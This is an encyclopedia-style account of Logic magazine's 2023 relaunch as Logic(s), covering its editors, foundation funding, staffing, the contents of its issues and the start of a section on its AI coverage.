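# Logic(s): the 2023 relaunch of Logic Magazine and its coverage of AI

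## Why Logic's founders handed the magazine over

Logic(s) is a small American print magazine about technology and its effects on society. Four friends and a designer started it in San Francisco as Logic, brought out the first issue in early 2017 and published eighteen issues. In January 2023 they passed it to J. Khadijah Abdurahman, a writer who had guest-edited one issue, and Xiaowei R. Wang, the designer among the five founders. Their statement "Logic(s): The Next Chapter" (Abdurahman and Wang, 2022) made the name plural and called the magazine "the first queer Black and Asian tech magazine". Logic(s) also gained a home at Columbia University and money from foundations, neither of which Logic had had. Its first issue, number 19, appeared in May 2023.

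### Against the gadget review

The four friends were Ben Tarnoff, Moira Weigel, Jim Fingal and Christa Hartsock, all Harvard graduates. Three of them came from the tech world, according to Harvard Magazine's March 2017 profile, *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions*. Tarnoff had moved to San Francisco for an engineering job. Fingal had gone from an internship at the literary magazine The Believer to a friend's music-recommendation company, and Hartsock had a developer fellowship at the nonprofit Code for America. Weigel, Tarnoff's wife, was finishing a doctorate at Yale and had published a book on the invention of dating. Sources differ on whether Wang was a fifth founder. The newsletter 5it (2017) listed four co-founders and credited Wang with creative direction, but all five signed the letter that opened the first issue, and the 2022 statement calls Wang a cofounder.

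Technology journalism began with product reviews, and Logic's founders thought it had never moved far beyond them. Their manifesto, preserved in Hugging Face's *logic magazine raw* (a copy of the magazine's text on a site for sharing datasets), complained that nobody could tell gadget reviews from advertising copy and declared that "most tech writing is shallow and pointless". They blamed the conditions reporters worked under rather than the reporters themselves. Press offices supplied appealing anecdotes about company founders, reporters were underpaid and had to file by the end of the day, and editors wanted stories that people would share. The resulting articles covered the same handful of executives and showed technology either saving the world or ruining it. Logic's founders wanted to ask how the tools worked, who paid for them, and whom they made richer or poorer. Weigel later told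 Sarah Leonard, in *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement*, that the gap lay "somewhere between TechCrunch and Jonathan Franzen", an industry news site and a novelist known for criticizing the internet.

In a retrospective that survives in another dataset of Logic's text on Hugging Face, the founders recalled putting up a website in October 2016 that promised a print magazine. They planned to publish one issue and continue if they were not losing money after it. Donald Trump's election a few weeks later changed the magazine's prospects. By the founders' account, it made many people in the industry reconsider what they were building, and the magazine developed alongside a new movement of tech workers, some of whom wrote for it.

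The editors paid for the first issue out of their savings and printed 500 copies. More than 60 percent of that issue's costs went to writers, as Harvard Magazine reported, and Fingal called paying writers fairly "a pretty political statement". The editors were unpaid and all had full-time jobs elsewhere. They hoped to raise enough money to employ at least one of themselves full time. Four years and twelve issues later, the magazine still employed none of the four founding editors full time, according to The Stanford Daily's *'Be shameless'* (2021), an account of a panel they gave at Stanford. When someone there asked how to support the magazine, they said to subscribe.

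### What the unpaid work consisted of

Much of the work of running Logic was packing and mailing. In the first year, the web shop sold subscriptions as one-off purchases that couldn't renew automatically, and the editors tracked them in a single large spreadsheet. Fingal once spent about three days in his dining room packing, addressing and stamping an entire issue by himself. Copies came back because of bad addresses, and sending the magazine abroad cost too much. The group eventually bought subscription software and had the printer mail the magazine at bulk rates. Fingal and Wang, looking back on this work in the Hugging Face dataset, were glad to be rid of it.

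Editing was harder to contract out. Wang said that Tarnoff edited many of the pieces when he was not watching his children, and that finding and bringing on writers took an enormous amount of time on top of everyone's paying jobs. Wang thought a magazine run this way must eventually either find a lot of money or accept that it will end.

Abdurahman and Wang gave much the same explanation in December 2022. The core team was mostly unpaid, they wrote, and burnout was "a constant concern". Subscriptions were the only source of revenue, since Logic had not raised the institutional or corporate funding that many nonprofit publications rely on. The magazine's shop also sold back issues and books, so by "subscriptions" they probably meant all payments from readers. Logic had always paid its contributors, they wrote, but its budget was too small to do enough for poor or historically marginalized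 writers, particularly Black, trans and disabled writers and queer writers of color. They gave no figures for subscribers, income or fees, so it is hard to say how close the magazine was to running out of money.

Logic paid its contributors, but finding writers was still a problem, seemingly because of the editing they needed. The magazine wanted people who knew a technology at first hand, and few of them had written for a general audience before. Abdurahman and Wang pointed out that Logic, unlike The Guardian, had no pool of trained writers and had to teach contributors as it went. Its unpaid editors had to spend more time on the less experienced writers. Academics were the easy alternative, since they had both the expertise and the time to write. Tarnoff told the editors of Reboot, a technology newsletter, that "the lazy version of Logic is the para-academic journal" and that an issue written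 mostly by academics was a sign that the editors had not worked hard enough.

### Beacons

By then the founders had seen that an outside editor could fill an issue. In December 2020 Tarnoff read an essay by Abdurahman called "On the Moral Collapse of AI Ethics" and, though they had never spoken, messaged her on Twitter to ask her to write for Logic. A couple of weeks later she replied that she would rather edit a whole issue. She wanted room for subjects that got little support, such as technology policy in the Global South and the core ideas of Black studies, and she wanted to offer an "alternate beacon" to people who were tired of only pointing out what was wrong. Tarnoff took the idea to the group, who liked it, and the managing editor, Alex Blasdel, spent much of the following year making the issue with Abdurahman.

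The result was Beacons, issue 15, which Logic and We Be Imagining, the project Abdurahman directed, jointly published in December 2021. In the opening essay, *A Body of Work That Cannot Be Ignored*, Abdurahman (2021) began with Google's dismissal of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and argued that the people who ought to be studying technology together were not reading one another. Computer scientists treated race as something technology affects, whereas she thought race had helped to make the technology. Scholars of Black studies had thought hard about catastrophe but had seldom made technology a central subject. She thought abolitionist organizers, who seek to end institutions such as prisons and police rather than reform them, were right to reject technical fixes for prisons but often missed how much technology was extending the prison system's reach.

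So she invited all of them into one issue. Julian Posada wrote about Venezuelans who label data for AI companies for low pay. SA Smythe discussed what Black study is, as distinct from university departments with similar names, and André Brock, Jr. rejected the idea that Black people are waiting on the wrong side of a digital divide. The issue also had a graphic story about internet shutdowns in Kashmir, poetry from prison, speculative fiction, and a zine for tweens by the artist Neta Bomani. In its shop blurb, Logic promised "a material strategy and vision for abolitionist technologies". Abdurahman was much less definite in her essay, where she wrote that she had preferred "love letters over a manifesto" and that the issue offered no single solution.

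In a postscript, Tarnoff explained why Logic had agreed to the handover, speaking only for himself. He said Abdurahman was giving the magazine a way to evolve. He conceded that the line about shallow and pointless tech writing had become "less defensible" since 2017, because there was now very good reporting on the industry and the criticism had mostly improved. But the belief persisted that the right experts, put in a room together, would sort everything out, and he had heard a prominent policy person propose exactly this at a conference. That room left out the people whose lives the technology was rearranging. He borrowed the feminist philosopher Nancy Hartsock's argument that a system of domination can only be fully understood from the position of those it dominates, and said Logic needed to look at technology "from below". This was harder than correcting bad journalism, and it required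 the very writers Logic had the least time to develop.

A year later Abdurahman and Wang called Beacons the pilot for the new magazine. They meant mainly its form, which put poetry, visual art and science fiction on an equal footing with the long essay and held an open invitation to fields that do not usually write about technology. Abdurahman had also anticipated the new name in her essay, writing "We be needing logics" after joking that the work punctured the myth in the title Logic.

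However, "pilot" is a description applied in hindsight. In his postscript, Tarnoff wrote as if the founders would carry on, and they did publish three more issues, *Clouds*, *Home* and *Pivot*. *Beacons* showed that Abdurahman could edit an issue and that Logic's team could work with her. It did much less to show how anyone could sustain regular production of such issues, since Tarnoff called the job "long and labor-intensive".

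### The decision to leave

The most direct account of the decision is an unattributed passage in the Hugging Face dataset, probably by Tarnoff. It dates from 2022 and very likely comes from issue 18, *Pivot*, in which members of the core team looked back on six years of work. The speaker says that Logic came together at a particular moment, and that the moment had passed, both in politics and in writing about technology. "Eventually, I started to feel like we had outlived our usefulness," he says. He told the others earlier that year, and they broadly agreed. They first thought of shutting the magazine down, but Abdurahman and Wang proposed reinventing it instead, and everyone loved the idea.

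The handover statement gives a slightly different account, putting burnout and money first and the need to move with the times after them. The two accounts are compatible, and Wang, who spoke about burnout as a member of the old team, had a part in both. But the founders were explaining why they were content to stop, while the new editors had to explain why the magazine should go on and what it would need, and a new funder can solve a shortage of money. The evidence doesn't establish either account as the real reason, since founders who still felt needed might have looked for grants, and salaries might have made them feel needed for longer.

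*Pivot* treated the change lightly. Its title was a joke about start-ups' habit of changing business plans when the first one fails, and its blurb, which the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces, described a turn "toward new editors, new voices" and, someday, new parties. Weigel had long joked that parties were the only real reason to start a magazine.

### The new editors

Wang represented continuity because they had been responsible for the magazine's look since the first issue and also facilitated Logic School, its teaching program. In *Reflecting on year 1 of Logic School* (Santos and Wang), Wang described participants who agreed that much had to change but were divided between fighting the present system and building something new. Outside the magazine, Wang worked on agriculture and on technology in China, often through community projects. RADII's *Beyond Techno-Orientalism* describes one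 of these, FLOAT, which flew kites carrying air-quality sensors in public parks.

Wang and Tarnoff also disagreed about what the magazine was for. When the two talked to Reboot's editors, Tarnoff said that Logic was an intellectual and cultural project, so it did not have to give readers a plan of action, as a union organizer would. His taste had moved away from polemic since 2017. Wang disagreed, saying that organizing is at heart about building community and that some people had begun to organize their workplaces after reading an article in Logic. The exchange, on Hugging Face, was friendly and does not indicate a split, but Wang, who thought of Logic as an organizing project, was the one who stayed.

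Abdurahman, who became editor in chief, came from outside the founding circle and had made her name as a critic of AI ethics. She was interested in how governments and companies use technology on people who have little say in it. In the handover statement, she and Wang therefore asked for more reporting on automated decision systems, software that scores or sorts people for an authority, for example to decide who gets benefits or which families a child-welfare agency investigates. They did not mention generative models, AI systems that produce text or images, which had become the main subject of technology news after OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks earlier.

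### One magazine, several dates

Logic never closed. The handover statement appeared in issue 18 on December 21, 2022, and ended with a call for pitches for issue 19, *supa dupa skies*. The Logic(s) shop lists the old and new issues in one numbered series. Issue 19 came out five months after issue 18, not much longer than the average gap of about four months between Logic's eighteen issues.

Sources disagree on the dates of both the founding and the relaunch. Leonard gives 2016 for the founding, as does Incite's *Logic(s) Magazine*, the project page of the Columbia institute that housed the magazine after the handover. The Stanford Daily gives 2017, and Tarnoff also spoke of starting in early 2017. The earlier year fits the decision to start a magazine and the website of October 2016, while 2017 fits the first printed issue. For the relaunch, Incite gives 2023, when the new editors took over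 and published their first issue. A staff announcement by Logic(s) (2024) gives 2022, presumably counting from the December statement.

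## How Logic(s) was funded, staffed and edited

The Ford Foundation approved $200,000 for the relaunch in November 2022, a month before the new editors, Abdurahman and Wang, announced it in their handover statement. They did not mention the grant in the statement.

### Columbia and the foundations

Ford made the grant to Columbia University, where Logic(s) became a project of Incite, an interdisciplinary research institute. Abdurahman had already founded We Be Imagining at Incite, according to Georgetown Law's short biography, *Khadijah Abdurahman*. Incite committed to three years of "administrative and other support" and aimed to make the magazine sustainable, but did not specify what the support included or what would count as sustainable. Columbia received the grants and donations, so donors' gifts were tax-deductible. Incite's executive director, Michael Falco, dealt with people who wanted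 to give directly or over several years.

The MacArthur Foundation's list of awards to Incite, *Columbia University, Interdisciplinary Center for Innovative Theory and Empirics*, shows two later grants: $250,000 over two years for the magazine, awarded in 2023, and $15,000 in 2024 for Calling the Conjurers, a four-day symposium in Toronto on technologies of Black life and study. In July 2024 the Ford Foundation approved another $300,000 for the two years from October 2024. The four grants total $765,000.

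Incite names a third funder, Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The size of its contribution does not appear to be public. Omidyar Network Fund's *Form 990-PF* (2024), a tax return that lists a year's grants, shows two payments of $45,000 to Columbia, one for research at its school of international affairs and one for its Labor Lab. Neither was for Logic(s), so the money probably came in a different year or by another route.

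While the first Ford grant and the large MacArthur grant overlapped, they were worth about $225,000 a year. A US print subscription cost $45, according to Logic(s)'s *Subscribe*, so the magazine would have needed 5,000 subscribers to take in as much, before paying for printing and postage. It has not published its circulation, but a magazine that had started so small is unlikely to have raised that much from its readers.

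Readers could also become members for $250 to $25,000 a year. The magazine says the scheme began in 2020, so the founders must have started it. By the time Logic(s) was at Columbia, it offered six tiers. The cheapest included a subscription, two gift subscriptions and early access to events. A $10,000 membership included a framed poster signed by the creative director, Bones Jones, and two tickets to a gala planned for 2025 or 2026. Most tiers also paid for memberships for "high-need individuals". The list seems to contain a mistake, because it shows a tax-deductible gift of $800 with a membership that costs $500.

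Abdurahman and Wang had committed Logic(s) to "an anti-capitalist framework", which they said they shared with the founders. In their statement, they did not discuss how this fit with taking foundation money, some of it from a technology fortune. They mentioned the lack of "institutional or corporate funding" only as a limit on what Logic could do. Abdurahman and the new managing editor, Sucheta Ghoshal, did not address the question in their letter opening issue 20 either. When the magazine discussed money, it mostly discussed wages, telling prospective subscribers that it could not do its work without paying the people who did it.

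### From pitch to print

Logic's unpaid editors had struggled to teach experts to write for a general audience. To address this, Abdurahman and Wang proposed raising pay "significantly" and running short writing courses called pop-up writing intensives. They also proposed setting aside money for outside "accountability facilitators", whom anyone working on a piece could turn to if they felt harmed.

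The pay is the easiest of these promises to check. In *Pitch Us*, posted before issue 20, Logic(s) offered roughly a dollar a word: $3,000 to $4,000 for a feature, $2,000 to $2,500 for an essay or short story, and $1,200 to $1,500 for a short piece. It offered $1,200 to $3,000 for a poem, comic or visual essay. Abdurahman and Wang did not give Logic's old rates, so the size of the raise is unknown. At an average of $2,000 a piece, an issue with 25 pieces would cost $50,000 in fees. Two such issues a year would use a little under half of what Ford and MacArthur were then providing.

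Logic(s)'s *Pitch Guidelines* asked writers what was at stake in the story, how the piece would question or complicate those stakes, and why they were the right person to write it. In a call for contributing editors, the magazine said it wanted analysis from people who came from the communities they wrote about, though it did not want to "deify individual identity".

Writers whose pitches were accepted could expect more help than Logic had been able to give. Incite's *Logic(s) grows its team with over twenty-five new copy editors* (March 2024) introduced thirteen developmental editing fellows. A developmental editor works with a writer on the argument and structure of a piece before a copy editor corrects the language. At Logic, Tarnoff had done much of this work. With about 25 pieces in an average issue, each fellow would have had about two to edit.

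Some of the fellows had edited or reported for years, and others were new to magazine work. Angela Chen had been on staff at WIRED and The Wall Street Journal, and Osahon Ize-Iyamu was a Nigerian writer of speculative fiction. Hannah Lucal researched state surveillance for Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights legal group. Ed Ongweso, who co-hosted a podcast on the political economy of technology, was also the magazine's finance editor. The magazine presented the fellowship as a chance to develop pieces that mixed criticism with fiction, fashion, poetry and performance.

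Simi Kadirgamar, who had checked facts at The New York Times and The Intercept, led seven other fact-checkers, and Sam Smith led eight other copy editors. Ali Alkhatib, a computer scientist who had also studied anthropology and had been interim director of a data ethics center in San Francisco, became the data science fellow. Six graduate students from a Penn State laboratory that studied computing and human cognition joined as technical consultants. Their subjects included machine learning, online privacy and climate modeling.

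The use of consultants suggests that the magazine changed where it expected to find technical knowledge. Logic had looked for writers who knew a technology from the inside. Logic(s) also wanted writers who had been subjected to one, such as people in prison. It could not count on them to know how a scoring algorithm worked, but the students could explain that. Neither the magazine nor Incite has described a particular article that the students helped with, so it is hard to say how much difference they made.

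Incite announced more than 25 additions in 2024. The announcement named 39 people in all but did not give their hours or pay. Most were probably freelancers, because Logic(s)'s *Membership* asked for help moving the magazine's editors, fact-checkers and copy editors from "the precarity of freelance opportunities" into full-time jobs with benefits. Logic(s) had far more people to share the work than Logic, but it was still raising money for permanent jobs.

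Some of the help was also temporary. Logic(s)'s *Opportunities* later listed the Penn State program among the magazine's past programs, and the magazine advertised for contributing editors to serve for one year. Short appointments give more people a start, and the magazine hoped to offer an "alternate career path" to people who did not want to compete for academic jobs. But they also require someone permanent to find and train new editors every year.

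The Opportunities page also describes a one-year fellowship for Palestinian journalists and storytellers, run with the Arab Reform Initiative, a research organisation. The magazine was still raising money for it in March 2024. Applicants could live anywhere, but priority went to early-career applicants who were in Palestine or in refugee camps, or who had recently been displaced.

There is less evidence that the magazine kept its other promises from 2022. MacArthur's description of its 2023 grant includes plans for sessions on pitching and developing stories and for workshops in specific creative forms, which sound like the promised writing intensives. The March 2024 announcement mentions neither the intensives nor the accountability facilitators. The facilitators were to come from outside and only when someone needed them, so a staff list would probably not include them, and the magazine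 may have used them without saying so.

In *Policy*, their editors' letter in issue 20, Abdurahman and Ghoshal also announced that they would publish two issues a year instead of the planned three, to "invest even more in each contributor". They wrote that an hour's conversation for the issue's interviews came to about 14,000 words, of which they cut around 10,000, partly for length and partly because the conversations contained "intimacies that don't need to be for everybody". When Victoria Copeland, a researcher who studies family policing, lost their voice, the editors did the interview by text.

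In March 2024, Incite expected issue 21 in June, but it dates the finished issue to September. Issue 22 followed in December, so the magazine still kept to its new schedule of two issues a year in 2024.

### Who was in charge

Abdurahman has been editor in chief throughout, but Wang's role is much less clear. In December 2022 the plan was for the two to lead the magazine together, with Wang staying on as creative director. When the magazine posted its rates for issue 20, some time in 2023, it described itself as "steered by editor-in-chief J. Khadijah Abdurahman" and did not mention Wang. Incite does not list Wang on its project team and names Bones Jones as creative director. Incite also credits Jones, Abdurahman and Falco on each issue from 19 to 22.

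If Incite's credits for issue 19 are accurate, Jones was involved from the first issue of Logic(s), and Wang may have given up the design work within a few months of the handover. Incite could also have applied its later team list to all the issues. Either way, Wang, the only founder who had stayed on, seems to have left the leadership within about a year. Neither the magazine nor Incite gives a date or reason for the departure.

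Ghoshal was managing editor by issue 20, in December 2023. An assistant professor at the University of Washington, she had earlier built language and editing tools for Wikipedia as a software engineer. Abdurahman had co-founded a project called The Otherwise School with Ghoshal's department, and Incite had supported Ghoshal's research. Incite calls her managing editor, but *Sucheta Ghoshal*, her University of Washington faculty profile, lists her as academic director of Logic(s). She may have changed jobs or held both titles. She and Falco both had full-time positions elsewhere, so the magazine still depended on people whose main salary came from another employer.

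### Leaving Columbia

Logic(s) used the shop description for *Issue 23*, its issue on land, to announce that it had left Incite, its home at Columbia, "by the skin of our teeth". It asked readers to donate, subscribe or become members, but did not say what had gone wrong.

Incite's description is calmer. It lists Logic(s) as a "Completed Project" dated 2023 to 2025, which fits the three years of support it had promised. Both descriptions can be true, since the support could have run its full term and still left the magazine in difficulty when it ended. Neither side has published a reason for the exit, and Incite hasn't said whether it thinks the magazine became the sustainable venture it had hoped for, though the appeal in issue 23 suggests that it had not.

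MacArthur's two-year grant dated from 2023 and would have run out at about the same time as Incite's support. Ford's second grant ran until September 2026, but Ford had awarded it to Columbia, and it is unclear whether any of the remaining money went with the magazine when it left. Either way, the grant period is now over.

Logic(s) had issue 23 on sale before the end of 2025. It was still the newest issue in the *Digital* section of the magazine's shop, which had a 2026 copyright notice and still described Logic(s) as appearing twice a year. The magazine does not seem to have announced a new host or an issue 24. It has not said that it is closing, and it may well be working on issue 24, since its last issues appeared at uneven intervals.

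Logic(s) had apparently not updated its fundraising pages after the move. An undated donations page still placed the magazine at Incite, gave Columbia's tax number and directed larger donors to Falco. Anyone who answered the appeal in issue 23 by following those instructions would have sent the money to Columbia, which the magazine had just left.

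## What the new editors promised and what they published

In December 2022, Abdurahman and Wang promised to change what the magazine published and how it paid for itself. Their main commitment was to "marrying our thought to the poor". They planned to explain technology using the ideas of poor Black people, other marginalized people and unemployed people, and to commission more reporting on automated decision systems.

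Abdurahman and Wang contrasted the first plan with the liberal phrase "centering the most harmed". A writer who follows that advice finds people whom a technology has hurt, records what happened to them as evidence, and explains it with theories from elsewhere. The editors wanted those people to supply some of the theory too.

The new editors' first issue included an interview with Maded Batara III, spokesperson for the Junk SIM Registration Network, which opposed a Philippine law on registering phone SIM cards. By the editors' account, Batara began with a Manila neighborhood of tightly packed houses, where people walk in and out of one another's homes. The editors concluded that these neighbors have "interdependent, connected privacies" to defend together. Arguments for privacy usually begin instead with an individual who wants to keep something from others.

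For the second plan, Abdurahman and Wang listed the systems they wanted to cover. Some decide who qualifies for housing or for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Others take refugees' fingerprints or pay them by phone. The editors thought these systems deserved more coverage because they affect so many people, and because authorities try them on the poor before extending them to everyone else. The second reason appeals to the self-interest of readers who are not poor, which is a little odd for a program meant to start from poor people's own thinking.

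The other commitments were easier to check. The magazine would cover Asia and Africa, where the editors thought most technology stories were about internet shutdowns or social networks that recognized too few languages. It would keep the mix of forms from Beacons, help trans, incarcerated and Indigenous writers get published, and run a regular column featuring high-school students. It would also publish book reviews that argued with the books, because reviews in the field tended to be "pleasant summaries".

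Abdurahman and Wang kept the long essays, the demanding editing and the founders' anti-capitalism. But they complained that critics threw words like capitalism onto a story "like garnish", and wanted writers to show how money connected to events in a particular place. They put less weight on Logic's older promise of a voice for "the rank-and-file tech workers who actually build the technologies", which is recorded in *Logic Magazine*, an entry in CLMP's directory of literary publishers.

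### Issue 19: supa dupa skies

The first issue under the new editors, *supa dupa skies (move slow and heal things)*, takes its title from Missy Elliott's 1997 debut album, and its subtitle reverses Facebook's old motto. The contents page gives May 17, 2023 as the release date of the "first edition". Incite dates the issue to September 1, which may refer to a later printing. The contents page has 23 entries, including four translations of other pieces in the issue.

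| Form | Original pieces | Translations | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 6 | 2 into Tamil | Yoruba divination, plantations and early computing, Uyghurs in China, Haitians at Guantánamo Bay, American prison mail, drivers in India |
| Interviews | 4 | 1 into Tamil, 1 into Afaan Oromo | Caste, Oromo knowledge, SIM registration in the Philippines, a queer dating game |
| Poems, fiction and an emoji essay | 4 | 0 | Among others, a sentient fungus and coming out as gay |
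| Dispatches | 2 | 0 | Islamic book illumination, coding as cooking |
| Editorial, fashion shoot and list of mutual-aid groups | 3 | 0 | |

Seven of the ten features and interviews were about Asia, Africa or Haiti, so the editors met their commitment to international coverage. They also came fairly close to meeting their commitment on literary work, at least by number of pieces.

The translations went beyond anything in the 2022 program. An interview about Oromo knowledge appeared in Afaan Oromo, the language of the Oromo people of Ethiopia and Kenya, so that people who held that knowledge could read it. Translating the interview with Murali Shanmugavelan, a scholar who opposes caste, into Tamil also made sense, because he had discussed a Tamil word. "Pariah" comes from the parai, a drum that Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order, played at ceremonies in southern India. The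 word became a caste insult there, and English speakers now use it for any outcast.

It is less clear whom the magazine hoped to reach with Agnee Ghosh's article in Tamil. She reported on drivers in Kolkata, where the main language is Bengali, and Bangalore, where the main language is Kannada but many people speak Tamil. Issue 20's contents page lists no translations.

Caste also shaped what the editors meant by a Black and Asian magazine. In the opening editorial, *The Rain*, they rejected the idea that all people of color are natural allies, and quoted Shanmugavelan's point that many South Asians are caste oppressors. They warned against treating caste violence and anti-Black racism as the same thing. They believed solidarity required people to attend to each other's suffering without pretending that it had one cause.

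Of the issue's contributors, Phillip Vance Smith, II, came closest to the 2022 program's aim of using poor people's ideas as theory, because he wrote from prison about a system that affected him. Prisons were hiring private companies to digitize prisoners' mail. The editors pointed out that there was no public comment on this because it was treated as a purchasing decision, and that the companies' software also tracked everyone who wrote to a prisoner. Prison mail is the only one of the seven possible subjects Abdurahman and Wang listed in 2022 that clearly appears in the contents of issues 19 and 20.

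In other pieces, a scholar or an artist often presented the ideas. Galaan Hayle, who studies technology and African indigeneity, described a visit to an Oromo medicine woman and explained how village houses, built of earth around a central pillar, organize social life. Zainab Aliyu compared computer memory with the Yoruba divination chains she knew through her grandmother. Both writers treated the traditions as sources of ideas about technology, as the editors had hoped, but neither the medicine woman nor the grandmother had a byline.

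The editors also asked in their editorial whether the magazine's own line of work, carefully recording the racist harm that technology companies do, had ever changed anything fundamental. Drawing on an essay by the scholar Sun-ha Hong, they argued that critics who rebut the industry's predictions also help spread them. They turned instead to Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and philosopher, who had criticized Marxists in Guyana for wanting only to organize the state differently. Wynter thought Black people first had to tell different stories about who they were and where they came from.

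The editors did not follow this argument strictly. Doing so would have left them with little use for the reporting on public software they had promised five months earlier. They published documentation of harm alongside the new kinds of story. Shamira Ibrahim's feature recalled how the United States detained Haitian migrants at Guantánamo in the 1990s and repeatedly tested their blood for HIV, and Ghosh's was about drivers' pay and conditions.

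### Issue 20: policy, family and Palestine

Issue 20, *Policy: Seductions and Silences*, followed on December 15, 2023. In its editorial, Abdurahman and Ghoshal complained that people think of policy only as rules that a state enforces. They thought the most anyone could win under that definition was a reform such as better police training. They preferred a broader meaning, the guidelines by which people plan their own lives, which they took from an interview with Safiya Noble, a scholar known for her work on racism in search engines.

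The issue is the best argument for mixing literary forms with reporting, because four of its pieces cover family policing from different sides. A writer named matthew contributed a memoir, part horror story, about losing his family and being raised by the evangelical Christians who adopted him. Angela Burton, who the magazine says lost her job for defending Black families, gave an interview, and the researcher Victoria Copeland gave the editors another by text message. The fourth piece analyzed the software that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to screen families. The issue thus included both an adoptee's account of removal and a study of the data, much as the 2022 program had proposed.

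Other contributors continued the international coverage. Kalundi Serumaga wrote about finding an archive of African state television in London and about the fight to save colonial records of Ugandan history. Another article traced the history of policing and caste in the Indian state of Telangana.

Palestine, which the program of December 2022 had not mentioned, was one of the magazine's main subjects a year later. The December 2023 issue appeared about ten weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel and the start of the war in Gaza. A letter by Abdurahman, "What Meaningful Words Remain To Be Said", directly followed the editorial, and its subtitle called the war a genocide. In "Mowing the Lawn", Ongweso, the finance editor, described how Israel used technology and deprived Palestinians of water to weaken their ability to resist. The title comes from a phrase that Israeli strategists have used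 for repeated military operations in Gaza.

The editors also used the war in Gaza as an extreme example of the state policy they wanted readers to look beyond. They opened the editorial with the scholar Jasbir Puar's description of Israeli rule as an "asphyxiatory regime of power", and presented it as the sort of thing most people imagine when they hear the word "policy".

The editors evidently expected to keep covering Palestine. Logic(s) said on its page for the Palestinian journalists' fellowship that the program would "strengthen the magazine's contributions to Palestine reporting". The theme of the next issue was also broad enough to include Gaza.

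### Issues 21 to 23

Incite dates issue 21, *Medicine and the Body*, to September 1, 2024. In Logic(s)'s shop description, *Issue 21*, the editors connected medical technology with the military. They wanted to offer a platform to people who had survived attempts to destroy their way of life, attempts funded or enabled by American weapons development and foreign policy. They did not name Gaza, but they had used similar language about it nine months earlier.

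Logic had once devoted an issue to bodies. Its editors were interested in how technology connects bodies "in new kinds of relationships". When their editorial appeared ahead of the issue, e-flux Conversations' *How Technology Is Reconfiguring our Bodies* praised it for avoiding the cliché that phones and the internet alienate people from their bodies. In issue 21, the new editors instead asked how computing was connected with early death.

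The issue also ran a science fiction story that wasn't about war, Liu's *Before We Were Born*. It is set in China in 2065, where a new tax makes a second child ruinously expensive. Xiaoyu has spent her life inside a machine that keeps her alive. Her mother, Yipei, is supposed to sign the papers that will end the treatment, and a hospital lets Xiaoyu borrow her mother's body for five hours beforehand. While using it, Xiaoyu learns about the papers from her father, who thinks he is talking to Yipei. She then finds a job offer that pays about as much as Yipei has earned from such work in sixteen years, enough to escape. The client is Yipei, who never signed and seems to have meant her daughter to keep the body. The story shows the cost of care through two people who can't afford it, a subject that fits the magazine's program better than the issue's stated theme.

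Issue 22, *Out of Place*, is dated December 1, 2024. Its theme was the long influence of slavery on technology, and the editors repeated Abdurahman's argument from Beacons that race had helped to make the technology. They used "out of place" to describe people who do not fit a system's predictions and whom the system either forces to conform or leaves out. The editors' description of the issue names no articles or contributors.

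Issue 23, *Land*, appeared in 2025. In its shop description, Logic(s) argued that digital technology always occupies land, citing a data center in Montevideo. The description features Gabrielle Harry's story "When They Call, You Answer", in which "teletowers" spare people from learning the languages their parents failed to pass on. The protagonist, Aniedi, plants seeds in an ancestor's garden, with catastrophic results. The editors suggested that the slow, frustrating work of learning a language might be the part worth keeping.

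### What they kept to

The new editors kept their main promises about subjects and forms. Asia and Africa were prominent in the first two issues, and at least four of the five issues include fiction or poetry. Issue 19 featured an incarcerated writer. The editors' idea of Indigenous writing was unusual for an American magazine. They applied the word "Indigenous" mainly to African peoples such as the Oromo, and they criticized African elites who call indigeneity a colonial invention.

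Students were supposed to have a regular column, but neither it nor the book reviews seem to have appeared. Both are missing from the contents of the first two issues of the relaunch, 19 and 20, and the shop descriptions of the next three issues do not mention them. Those descriptions are short and could have left out a column, so either may have appeared later.

The magazine grew, but by less than it claimed. In March 2024 Incite announced that Logic(s) had gone from about eleven black-and-white articles an issue to an average of 25 pieces in full color. Only issues 19 and 20 were out by then. Their contents pages list 23 and 18 entries, an average of 20.5, or 18.5 without the translations. Counting each poem separately would bring the average a little closer to 25, and the printed issues may have included pieces that the website left out.

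Even the lower figure is about two-thirds more than eleven. The yearly total grew much less because there were fewer issues. At three issues a year, Logic would have published about 33 articles, while two issues of 18 or 19 pieces come to about 37.

### Reception

Logic(s) attracted very little public comment as a magazine, and there seems to have been no full review. The City Reader, a website that lists magazines, welcomed the larger format, colorful pages and many images, and called the result "A whole new Logic(s)!" A blog page headed *Publication* praised Liu's story as "excellent science fiction" and compared it to the work of Ted Chiang. Neither notice assesses the magazine's politics or reporting.

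No prominent critic has made the obvious objection that a technology magazine with fashion shoots, poems and an adoption memoir has moved away from technology. Judging by titles and summaries, about 11 of the 19 original pieces in issue 19 and about nine of the 18 in issue 20 deal directly with digital technology or computing, which gives the objection some support.

The editors would not have accepted the distinction. On the contents page of issue 20, Abdurahman and Ghoshal wrote that a "legitimately technological undertaking must deeply engage with poetry" and with testimony from oppressed people. The pieces on family policing support this view, since readers can judge screening software better if they know what losing a family is like. The fashion shoots are harder to defend this way. In issue 19 the editors presented Bones Jones's layered costumes as an alternative to the sleek minimalism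 of computer hardware. That comparison explains why they liked the clothes, but readers learn little about the hardware from it.

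## How Logic and Logic(s) write about AI

Logic's last issue came out three weeks after ChatGPT, and every issue of Logic(s) has come out since. Differences in how the two magazines wrote about chatbots may therefore reflect timing as much as editorial choices. The comparison is fairer for older subjects, such as software that scores people, which both magazines could have covered at any time.

### Logic before ChatGPT

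Logic's text on Hugging Face includes an essay on computerized therapy that goes back to ELIZA, a chatbot the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum released in 1966. ELIZA imitated a therapist by turning users' statements into questions, and many users believed it understood them, though it did not. The essay explains how the program worked and how Weizenbaum turned against his own field, calling the idea of a computer psychotherapist "perverse" in 1976.

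The magazine also covered automated decisions by governments, a subject that Abdurahman and Wang later said needed more attention. One article described Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, in which an algorithm generated debt notices for welfare recipients. Many of the debts were wrong, and some did not exist. A man on a government pension received a bill for $4,500, and months later officials cut it to $65. The writer thought recipients had also lost the chance to tell their side of the story, since the welfare agency left 29 million calls unanswered in 2016.

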